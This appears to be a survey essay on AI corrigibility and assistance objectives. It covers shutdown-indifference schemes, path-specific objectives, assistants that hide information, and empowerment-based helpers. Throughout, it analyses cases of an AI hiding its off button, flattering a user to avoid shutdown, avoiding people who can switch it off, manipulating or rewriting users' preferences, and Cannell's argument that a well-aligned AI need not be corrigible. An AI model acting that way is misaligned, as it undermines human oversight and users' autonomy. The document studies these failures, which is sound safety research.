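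In that post, Taylor formalized Chris Olah's idea that the AI should weight the two cases by the actual probability of a press but treat this probability as fixed while comparing its options. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI has ten steps and can make one paperclip at each. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips. The AI gets a point per paperclip if the human never presses the button, and a point per idle step if the human does. If the AI expects no press, it makes paperclips, which leads to a press, but if it is sure of a press, it stays idle and the human never presses. Another reader worked out that the AI should therefore randomize, staying idle throughout with probability 4/9 and otherwise working until the press. This earns 10/9 points on average. Stopping at seven paperclips would earn 7 points, but only by preventing the press, and the objective tells the AI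 to ignore that influence.

### What the AI no longer has a reason to do

An AI that ignores its effect on a person's decision also has no reason to inform that person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) studies assistants that have the same goals as their users when neither can see everything. In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −½ on average, so she skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets ½ on average.

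The log helps only by informing her decision. If we hold her decision fixed, running the experiment is worth −½ and not running it is worth 0, with or without the log. An assistant scored this way has no reason to turn logging on. Manipulation and useful information both affect the outcome through her decision, so an objective that ignores this effect removes the incentive for both.

Causal indifference gives the AI only a partial reason to keep the off switch working. The AI has to be able to stop under do(H = 0), so it has a reason to maintain everything between the request and the shutdown, but not what lies between the person and the request. If H stands for the state of the button, a jammed button does not lower the AI's expected utility, because the intervention sets the button to pressed whether or not a person could press it.

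### Blocking one path and leaving the others

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea from a shutdown request to any part of the world that an AI shouldn't use as a means to an end. They call such a part *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The AI scores an action a by

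E[U(a, Z₀)],

where Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action, and everything else responds to a. The action can't change Z₀, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the delicate part. Causal indifference is the special case in which the delicate part is the human's request.

In a small test environment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it. An ordinary reward maximizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed, the short way appears blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way.

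If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the clear path. They intended this, because the objective removes only the reason to push the person in. It doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid pushing people, so the agent would still shove past someone if that saved time.

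Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated news recommender that earns a point per click. Its users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them, and an ordinary recommender gradually makes their tastes more predictable. When they treated tastes as delicate, the tastes drifted more slowly and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which changes their tastes whether or not it gains from the change. The method is therefore safe only if the side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as hard to prove.

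These objectives are also hard to implement. When a task lasts more than one time step, experiments alone can't identify the path-specific effect, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They must also observe at least some of the delicate part, which is difficult if it is a person's beliefs.

### Changed compared with what?

The objective depends on the default that defines Z₀. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers either simulate how the delicate part would develop under a policy they trust, assume it follows some natural trend, or freeze its value at the present one. For the news recommender, the trusted policy was to recommend at random, and this worked marginally better than the other two defaults.

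The choice can reverse what the AI does. Suppose a music service will play a listener either jazz or pop for a month. Today she would rate jazz 6 and pop 3. A month of jazz wouldn't change these ratings, but after a month of pop she would rate pop 9 and jazz 2. After a random mix of the two, she would rate jazz 5 and pop 6.

If the service maximizes her rating at the end of the month, it plays pop, because 9 is more than 6. If it freezes her tastes at today's values, it plays jazz. If it uses the random mix as its default, it plays pop, because 6 is more than 5. In this last case it has no incentive to change her tastes, but it changes them as much as in the first case. The default also doesn't determine whether the change is good for her, which depends on whether the month of pop widened her tastes or weakened them.

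*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) proposes penalizing the shift in preferences. Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid side effects, but it still needs a baseline to measure the shift against. If the listener's tastes would have changed anyway, penalizing any departure from today's tastes gives the service a reason to keep them from changing.

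In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues consider which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change over time. An AI that serves someone's current preferences has no reason to help them acquire a taste they would later be glad to have, while an AI that serves their future preferences has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

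### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as its user must sometimes hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her strictly more information.

In the main example, a user asks for a list of ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her system. The assistant knows which ones work. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list. The best it can do is remove the incompatible ones. She can then trust the list and pick any available version on it.

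The assistant wouldn't need to remove anything if it could tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that a free and unlimited channel to the user always makes such interference unnecessary, but they point out that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood. If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. If she doesn't know this, the same filter can conceal things from her. They also prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy by what it tells a user who knows that policy, there is always an optimal solution without interference.

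Another of their examples is closer to deception. An assistant tries to learn whether a user prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary ones. Only ordinary machines are available, so it disguises one as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. This helps it choose for her later. If she simply picks what she likes, the assistant can't do as well without the disguise, even if it can send her messages. It no longer needs the disguise if she can tell it her preferences.

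Hiding information from people can also be worthwhile because they make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two command settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close. With the summary, she compares 4 with 0 and gets an average value of about 3.93. She gets only about 3.86 with the manual, because she often chooses the worse setting when the better one is worth 1.

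Emmons and colleagues then simulated a user choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, the most it could. This raised her average payoff but left her with one option, so the assistant was effectively choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding that many products took away too much of her information. These results come from theory and simulations without human subjects, but they show that an assistant can have the right goals and still take the choice away from the user.

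### Paying the AI not to refuse

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, revives the idea of compensation. His method converts an AI's goal into one that accepts updates, including shutdown. It first gives the AI a free way to refuse any update, and then pays it a small bonus for not refusing. The AI's reward for an action is

Q(action, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, or Q(action, refuse) if it doesn't,

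where Q is the total future reward it predicts under its original goal if it takes the action and refuses updates. The AI maximizes this one step at a time, so it has no reason to protect its ability to earn more later.

For the chatbot, leaving the button alone and refusing to stop is worth 10, and hiding the button is worth 9. With a bonus of ½ for accepting shutdown, leaving the button alone and accepting is worth 10.5, and hiding it and accepting is worth 9.5. The chatbot loses nothing by refusing to stop, so it has no reason to hide the button, and the bonus makes accepting shutdown better than refusing.

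Under utility indifference, an AI could gain by manipulating its own beliefs so that it expected a high reward before shutting down. Hudson avoids this by compensating the AI after it has chosen an action but before it acts. He proves the method works for any goal that doesn't include preventing updates for its own sake. If the AI's goal affects how the world responds only by determining whether updates take hold, the method also doesn't reduce performance until an update arrives. An extension covers other programs the AI creates. It lets the AI refuse updates on their behalf and penalizes it for creating any that would resist correction.

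The method assumes that refusing an update loses the AI nothing and that every other way of preventing one loses it something. Flattery breaks the second assumption because it adds half a minute of conversation. That makes it worth 11 with the bonus, so the chatbot flatters its user. Hudson's definition of corrigibility allows this because it requires only that the AI's best actions would be the same if updates never took effect, and the chatbot would flatter the user for the extra half minute anyway. Hudson acknowledges that his method covers only obedience, and that any incentive to keep the human informed or to make shutdown harmless has to come from the original goal.

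He tested the method with small neural networks in two grid-based games. In one, an agent has to cross two tiles that can shut it down, and it should disable only the one that isn't a legitimate control. When the legitimate control was active, agents trained with the transformation accepted its shutdown signal in 89% of runs in one version of the game and 92% in another. This is about as often as possible, since the signal came only 90% of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in less than 10% of runs, including some that received a large reward for shutting down.

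In the other game, an agent collects fruit, and picking supervised fruit can trigger an update to its goal. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces per run, while ordinary agents picked 7.82 and refused the updates. Transformed agents picked supervised fruit and accepted almost every update. Neither game includes a person whom the agent could persuade not to send the signal.

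## Assistance via Empowerment: helping a person by widening what they can do

Removing an AI's reasons to interfere with a person does not give it a reason to help her, but rewarding it for increasing her options, or empowerment, can. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed empowerment as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Those laws require robots not to harm humans or let them come to harm, to obey human orders unless this would cause harm, and to protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two laws.

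To apply these laws, a robot would need a definition of "harm", and courts still disagree about what the word means. Salge and Polani instead gave the robot three quantities to calculate, each a channel capacity.

### Three laws as three channels

The First Law becomes *human empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to what she later perceives. The Second becomes *human-to-robot transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from her actions to what the robot perceives. The Third becomes the robot's own empowerment.

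In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way. The laser doesn't affect the robot, which can stop the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes her empowerment steps in front of the laser, although nobody has programmed it to protect anyone. This happens only when she is close enough to walk past the laser. Her empowerment is low when the robot is right next to her, because it is in her way, and the robot's position makes no difference once it is too far away to affect her.

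Transfer empowerment is a looser substitute for obedience. If the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see her, transfer empowerment is high wherever it has a clear view of her. But it would be just as high if the robot always moved the opposite way, like the chatbot that always does the opposite of what its user asks. Salge and Polani expect that people could learn how the robot responds and use their own movements as commands.

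The robot's own empowerment can work against the person's control. In another simulation, the robot shuts down for safety whenever the person comes too close. Its empowerment is then zero, so it keeps more empowerment by staying away. The person's influence over the robot is greatest in a ring around her, where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. Salge and Polani explain that control over something two agents share is a limited resource, so if one has all of it, the other has none. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid people who can switch it off, an incentive of the kind that utility indifference was meant to remove.

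Ranking the three quantities doesn't resolve the conflict. Some action can almost always increase human empowerment slightly, so a robot that put human empowerment first would never act on the other two. A weighted sum is more flexible, but someone has to choose the weights. In a dungeon game that Salge and Polani discuss, a companion character using such a sum let the player take a minor wound while it saved itself, then dealt with the player's attacker. That choice breaks the order of Asimov's laws, but the player may well prefer a small wound to losing the companion. Salge and Polani conjecture that over a long enough period, human empowerment alone would produce all three kinds of behavior, since a broken robot can't help anyone later.

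That depends on how far ahead the robot can calculate. Salge and Polani consider their method best suited to immediate dangers, such as a bullet or a fall into a pit. Environmental laws prevent later damage by restricting what people can do now, and a robot with a short horizon would count only the restriction.

### Opening doors instead of guessing goals

Du and colleagues used human empowerment as a training reward and, as far as they knew, were the first to test such an assistant with real people. Most assistants instead try to infer a person's goal from her actions, and they may get it wrong. In the paper's opening example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. She wants to go through C, but the robot infers that she wants B and opens that. A robot that maximizes her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D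 as well would not increase her empowerment, because neither gives her anywhere new to go.

"Assistance via Empowerment" also aims to keep the person as the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, the robot is meant to clear a path and let her walk rather than carry her past them.

Its reward is

R = R₀ + c · E(s),

where R₀ is any ordinary reward, such as a penalty for collisions, E(s) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment in her current state s, and c is a weight of zero or more. The assistant learns to maximize the total over time, with later rewards counting for less.

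E(s) doesn't depend on what the person will choose, but the total does, because the assistant receives E(s) in each state she reaches. The assistant gains whenever she moves to a state with many options and stays there.

### Estimating options from ten random tries

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for an assistant that learns while somebody uses it. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works for problems with few states and actions, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. In the video game from Du and colleagues' user study, a player chooses among six actions at each step, so there are more than 60 million possible sequences of ten actions. Approximate methods for continuous movement existed, but they were also too slow.

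Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy for empowerment. From the current state, the computer simulates ten random sequences of actions and calculates the variance of the final positions, which measures how spread out they are. If the positions are widely scattered, the person presumably has many options. The researchers checked the proxy against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright, where a small push can send it either way.

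But a greater spread of outcomes doesn't always mean greater empowerment. Suppose one state leads to either of two places 10 meters apart, and another leads to any of five places in a row, one meter apart. The first gives a person log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment and the second gives her log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits. If random actions are equally likely to end in any of the available places, the variances are 25 and 2, so the proxy is higher for the state with fewer options. Random noise can also raise the proxy while lowering empowerment. Gusts of wind, for example, could increase the spread of a vehicle's final positions while reducing the driver's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes weak noise that is about the same everywhere.

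### A person boxed in by blocks

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid, using a simulated person who heads straight for a goal square but can't move the heavy blocks in her way. The assistant can see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block to any adjacent free square. She starts either in a corner behind two blocks or in the center with a block on each side.

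The goal-inference assistant assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates it whenever she moves. The empowerment assistant simulates 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each condition, and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached her goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rates and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

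| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
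| Maximizes the proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true goal. Otherwise, the assistant using it sometimes moved a block onto the person's goal. She then stopped beside the block and waited. Because she no longer moved, the assistant learned nothing more about what she wanted. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would move the block away, because this gives her another place to go.

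Empowerment was slower, taking almost twice as many steps in the center as goal inference with a correct candidate. The averages leave out trials in which the person never reached the goal, so they make goal inference with a bad list look faster than it was. The test also suits empowerment because every trial began with the person trapped, and for a trapped person, gaining options is nearly the same as getting closer to a goal.

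### Twenty people land a spacecraft

Du and colleagues' user study used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft down to a site between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot receives the player's inputs and replaces one only if it rates another action as better by some margin. The copilot can't see the landing site and works from the player's last 20 inputs, but it does receive a reward for landing there. The study therefore tested what the empowerment term adds to a task reward, not whether it can replace one.

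They began with simulated pilots, each with a different handicap, and tried weights for the empowerment term from 0.00001 to 10. A weight of 0.001 worked best. One pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time and, on its own, landed successfully in 11.6% of games. An ordinary copilot reduced this to 8.5%, while a copilot with the empowerment term raised it to 30.7%. For a pilot that kept repeating its previous action, the term made almost no difference.

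Another pilot did nothing, so it had no actions whose effects a copilot could increase. It still landed in 5.9% of games with the ordinary copilot and 9.7% with the empowerment copilot. The proxy measures how widely the lander can move, which is the same whether the pilot or the copilot is steering. In this game, the "human empowerment" term therefore rewards the copilot for keeping the *craft* maneuverable.

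Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with an ordinary copilot and 50 with an empowerment copilot. Both copilots kept learning during these games. Du and colleagues varied the order and didn't tell the players how the copilots differed. The players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

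The players also rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). On whether they had enough control over the lander, they gave the empowerment copilot an average of 4.7 and the ordinary one 3.6. Taken alone, this difference would usually count as significant, with a p-value of 0.025. But with seven statements, there is a good chance that at least one will show such a difference by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by seven, which gives 0.175, well above the usual limit of 0.05. After the correction, the only significant difference was that players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier.

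They also tended to agree that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful controls, with an average rating of 4.5, compared with 5.35 for the ordinary copilot. Their comments suggest that the empowerment copilot kept the lander slower and steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. The study is good evidence that the empowerment term helped people land, but much weaker evidence that it left them more in control.

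### The copilot that wouldn't land

When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a lander can go in many directions in midair but has no options left once it is on the ground.

A simplified version of the game shows how the weight produces this. Suppose a landing earns 100 points, running out of time loses 100, and each step in the air adds c points for empowerment. Landing after 200 steps earns 100 + 200c, while hovering for the full 1,000 steps earns 1,000c − 100. If later points count as much as earlier ones, hovering scores higher whenever c is greater than ¼.

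The same problem can arise wherever an AI maximizes someone's options. People value options partly because they can use them, but using one often means giving up others, so the AI has a reason to stop people from using their options.

How often this happens depends on the horizon. Suppose the person in the hall with four doors can also stay where she is. Within one move, she can be in the hall, the kitchen, the study or the garden, so her empowerment is 2 bits. From the kitchen, she can only stay or return to the hall, so her empowerment there is 1 bit. An assistant that calculates one move ahead therefore scores higher if she stays out of the kitchen. With a horizon of two moves, she can reach all four places from the kitchen too, so her empowerment is 2 bits in either room. But if the garden doors lock behind her, going out leaves her with 0 bits at any horizon, so the assistant always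 has a reason to keep her inside.

The assistant could hold the garden doors shut, but then she would have only three places to go, and her empowerment in the hall would fall to about 1.58 bits. Talking her out of going would not lower her empowerment. An assistant that maximizes her empowerment would therefore do better by manipulating her than by shutting the doors.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained assistants to maximize the number of states another agent can reach. Some did better than assistants trained directly to cooperate. In one grid, there was a large reward for the other agent at the end of a narrow tunnel. The assistant blocked the path when its horizon was short, since an agent in a tunnel has few places to go, but got out of the way when its horizon was long enough.

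Du and colleagues accept that empowerment alone doesn't suit every task, and also use the example of a goal inside a tunnel. Their copilot needed its landing reward for the same reason. They propose that an assistant help with a goal when it can infer one reliably, and otherwise increase the person's options.

Empowerment began as something closer to a tie-breaker. An early paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv is titled *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, and Salge and Polani wanted a rule for choosing among equally good ways of doing a job. They describe an agent that keeps the option of jumping off a cliff but doesn't jump. That is sensible at a cliff, but an assistant that keeps a person's options open in the same way would also discourage her from taking steps she has good reason to take. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a couple who decide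 to have a child. They will have far fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

### Is empowerment almost all we need?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) made the much bolder claim that an advanced AI could empower people and let them pursue their own goals, without needing a detailed model of human values. His argument relies on what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence: knowledge, wealth, health and influence are useful for almost any long-term goal. Cannell argued that the further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble a plan for gaining power, whatever they want in the end.

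In Cannell's mathematical version, a result t steps in the future counts βᵗ times as much as one today, where β is between 0 and 1. He proposes that as β approaches 1, the plan that maximizes a person's power becomes as good as the plan that maximizes what she values, for a wide range of things she might value. The two plans can be quite different for someone who cares a lot about this year.

In a comment, Charlie Steiner compared people's values to rivers that all run into the same ocean. He worried that an AI designed only to make him powerful would ignore what he wanted the power for and would prefer that he never use any of it up. Its best strategy would be to persuade or rewrite him until he wanted power for its own sake. This is the problem of the garden doors again, but with an AI that can change what a person wants as well as what she does.

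Cannell's essay partly accepts this, answering "yes and no" to whether such an AI would try to change our brains and values. Using clever words to steer people toward greater empowerment would be an easy early step. Later, the AI might alter human minds if those minds limited human power, though he thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. He also argues that a superhuman AI could usually do more for a person by gaining wealth on her behalf than by changing her, and that it would have to preserve her identity, or it would be empowering someone else.

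Another reader asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that gathers resources and then gives them to someone from an AI that brainwashes her into being more power-hungry, so that she gathers more herself. Cannell replied that gathering resources for her would be more effective. That may be true of a very capable AI, but it is only a prediction about effectiveness, and nothing in the formula penalizes brainwashing itself.

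Cannell also thinks an AI that already has the right goal does not need to be corrigible. A reader, JenniferRM, asked what his AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of a full life. He answered that an AI maximizing only her empowerment would not want her to give up. She objected that if she has to overpower or negotiate with the AI, people need corrigibility after all, and that the same would apply to smaller losses of power. Cannell thinks a well-designed AI should prevent suicide, so he counts this case in favor of his proposal.

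Stephen Zhao raised less extreme cases, such as a tourist who takes a submarine deep into the ocean or a protester who asks friends to tie her to a tree. People sometimes want to commit themselves and accept the consequences. Zhao cited the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximize.

Cannell replied that the game was too short to be a fair test. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot could spend years on the surface afterward, landing safely would give her the most options. He is right that a longer horizon can remove some failures, as it did in the tunnel. But Zhao pointed out that someone has to choose the horizon, and that an AI with a very long one would have people save money and never spend it. A longer horizon also doesn't help when someone wants to make a choice that permanently reduces her options.

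Cannell later narrowed his claim. He wrote that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, which he considers the hardest part to learn, and that an AI could learn the short-term part directly from people. His AI would therefore need to learn some human values and decide how much weight to give them relative to empowerment, much as Du and colleagues had to choose c.

Another objection in the comments applies at any horizon. Suppose an AI puts a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. If the box has four buttons, each leading to a different future, she has 2 bits of empowerment. She can pick the future she wants if the buttons are labeled. If the AI scrambles the connections and removes the labels, she gets that future only one time in four, but her empowerment is still 2 bits.

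Cannell had noticed a related problem himself. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula, read strictly, treats that money as already within your reach. He suggests counting only the states that a person could realistically bring about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly criticizes channel capacity for ignoring people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals. Measuring how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals would deal with the problem of the unlabeled buttons, and would also credit the AI for options that people use up.

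### Where the 2020 method broke down

Later experiments showed that Du and colleagues' 2020 method works only in simple settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports a rerun of the grid test with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, the 2020 method learned faster than the paper's new method and eventually performed as well. With more blocks, it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The goal-inference assistant from 2020 also failed on the harder grids.

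The paper also compares the methods in three kitchens from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The table gives the average rewards for the 2020 method and a random assistant.

| Kitchen | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, the person did far better with an assistant that moved at random than with one using the earlier method. The newer method did better than both in all three kitchens. Instead of the spread of random tries, it uses effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when she behaves as she actually does. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the general idea to assistants that write code.

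Du and colleagues' method also accounts for only one person's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant trained to help its user learned to leave a bystander trapped in a corner. The newer method is clearly better at the tasks in the 2024 comparison, but that comparison used simulated people, so we can't tell from it whether real players would feel more in control.

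## Empowerment measured from people's actual behaviour, in games and in writing code

Empowerment counts every option a person could use, including those she never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues, instead measures effective empowerment, the mutual information between her actions and later states, computed from how she actually behaves.

The hall has doors to the kitchen, the study and the garden, so anyone standing in it has an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Someone who goes to the kitchen half the time, and to the study and the garden a quarter of the time each, has an effective empowerment of 1.5 bits. For someone who splits her time evenly between the kitchen and the study, it is 1 bit, and for someone who always goes to the kitchen, it is 0. Locking the garden doors would change effective empowerment only for someone who sometimes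 goes to the garden.

Effective empowerment can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of quantity "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower-bound estimate of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls it "empowerment", so that word can refer to either the maximum or the effective quantity.

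The full objective adds up the information over time:

E[ Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ],

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state, and s⁺ is a state drawn at random from later steps, with nearer steps more likely. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Because of the sum, an assistant has a reason to bring the person into situations where her actions will matter later.

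Myers and colleagues measured empowerment from a person's actual behaviour partly because they could record it, but could not record how she would behave if she used her options in the best possible way. They also argue that their measure favours the states she wants to reach over states in general.

### Learning the score from recorded play

Calculating the mutual information directly would require knowing the probability of every later state after every action, which is infeasible when each state is an image of a busy kitchen. Myers and colleagues instead estimate it with contrastive learning, in which neural networks learn to tell true pairs from false ones.

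They take a batch of moments from recorded play. Each consists of a state, what the person and the assistant did in it, and a state that came later. One network sees the state and both actions, and has to pick out the later state that really followed from among those belonging to other moments in the batch. To do this well, it must learn how much likelier each later state is after these actions than it is in general. Another network does the same task without seeing what the person did. The difference between their scores is, apart from a constant, an estimate of

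log [ P(later state | state, person's action) / P(later state | state) ].

A person in the hall goes to the kitchen half the time, and to the study and the garden a quarter of the time each. Seeing her walk to the kitchen door raises the probability that she ends up in the kitchen from ½ to 1, a ratio of 2, or 1 bit. For the study and the garden, the probability rises from ¼ to 1, a ratio of 4, or 2 bits. Her effective empowerment for one move is the average, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

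The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error, while the networks keep learning from the new play. In the grid with movable blocks, an assistant that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than one that also planned for later rewards.

### A picture that suits the older measure better

Myers and colleagues also describe empowerment geometrically. Each action a person could take leads to a probability distribution over later states. If only three later states are possible, we can draw each distribution as a point in a triangle, where each corner means that one state is certain. The points span a shape, which grows when an assistant moves a block out of the person's way. On this account, maximizing effective empowerment means making the shape as large as possible.

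To make this precise, they equate the mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the furthest point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. But the two are equal only if the person chooses her actions with frequencies that attain channel capacity. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, in general, mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often she takes each action. When the weights maximize mutual information, all the actions she uses are equally far from the average, and no other action is further away.

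The gap can be large. If the hall leads only to the kitchen and the study, and someone goes to the kitchen nine times in ten, the distances are about 0.15 bits for the kitchen and 3.3 bits for the study. Her effective empowerment is the average of these distances, weighted by how often she goes to each room, which is only 0.47 bits. Opening a door that she never uses would enlarge the shape without changing her effective empowerment. The picture therefore shows what a person could do, which is the older notion of empowerment.

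### When more influence means more reward

Measuring influence is useful to an assistant only if influence helps people get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection between the two, which they believe is the first of its kind. For a γ close enough to 1,

average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment),

where e is about 2.718 and the average runs over all the goals the person might have. The number β describes how reliably she chooses. At 0 she would act at random, and at high values she nearly always takes the best action.

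The theorem guarantees only a minimum reward. Quadrupling effective empowerment doubles that minimum, but the actual reward may already have been well above it. For a given effective empowerment, the minimum is also lower for people who choose more reliably, because β is in the denominator.

In their proof, Myers and colleagues consider a future so distant that the effect of any single move has worn off. A person's moves then carry information about that future only because they reveal her goal. If she chooses noisily, her moves reveal little about her goal unless the better ones earn her noticeably more reward, so the information is tied to the reward.

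The theorem assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so she is as likely to want to be stuck in a corner as to be at the stove. Real people want a few things and are indifferent or averse to most others. Myers and colleagues write that a different spread of goals would need a correction term favoring the states people are more likely to want. Designers would need to know something about human goals to calculate that term, but the method was meant to work without such knowledge.

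Another assumption is that every state can be reached from the starting point, however far ahead one looks. This is reasonable for a game that keeps restarting, but it fails when something can't be undone, as with death, a garden whose doors lock behind you, and most decisions people agonize over.

The person must also be noisily rational, meaning that her probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the reward she expects from it. This is a strong requirement, because to form that expectation she has to know how the assistant will respond to whatever she does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that rewiring an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome leaves the information between goals and outcomes unchanged. It also cites an example from research on assistive interfaces, in which randomly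 reassigning a user's keys doesn't change the information between her keypresses and what happens next. The noisily rational person in the theorem would know about the new keys and adjust. A real user might not, and a user misled by the AI wouldn't, so the theorem offers no protection against deception.

### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the block-moving test. On the harder grids, where the 2020 empowerment assistant did worse than random play, their method earned significantly more. The assistant that inferred the person's reward and the one that inferred her goal both failed on those grids.

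In the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant fetched and carried items for a simulated cook, a program trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives average rewards. The reward-inference assistant tries to infer the cook's goals from its actions.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
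| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant trained on effective empowerment beat the random one by 21% to 40%. Moving at random works fairly well in these kitchens, and reward inference hardly improved on it in any of them. In the cramped room, the assistant using reward inference earned little more than half as much as the random one.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot nearby was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the cook's lead, because helping to fill the pot the cook started gives the cook's action more effect. A cook in a hurry might have preferred help with the nearly full pot.

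The method requires the assistant to see every action the person takes and to learn by trial and error while working with her. Both are easy to arrange in a game, but elsewhere a person's actions may be hard to observe, and the assistant's errors have real consequences for people.

### Leaving the unpredictable parts to the programmer

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Evan Ellis and colleagues later trained coding assistants that suggest how to continue a program, and the programmer can accept or reject each suggestion. Their method, Empower, avoids the trial and error because it needs only examples of finished text.

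Much of any program is routine. A programmer who types it has little influence over how the program turns out, because anyone could have guessed what she would type. In mathematical terms, the information that her next piece of text carries about the later program can't exceed the entropy of that piece:

I(next text; later program | text so far) ≤ H(next text | text so far).

If the next piece is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so her effective empowerment at that point is also low and the assistant may as well write it.

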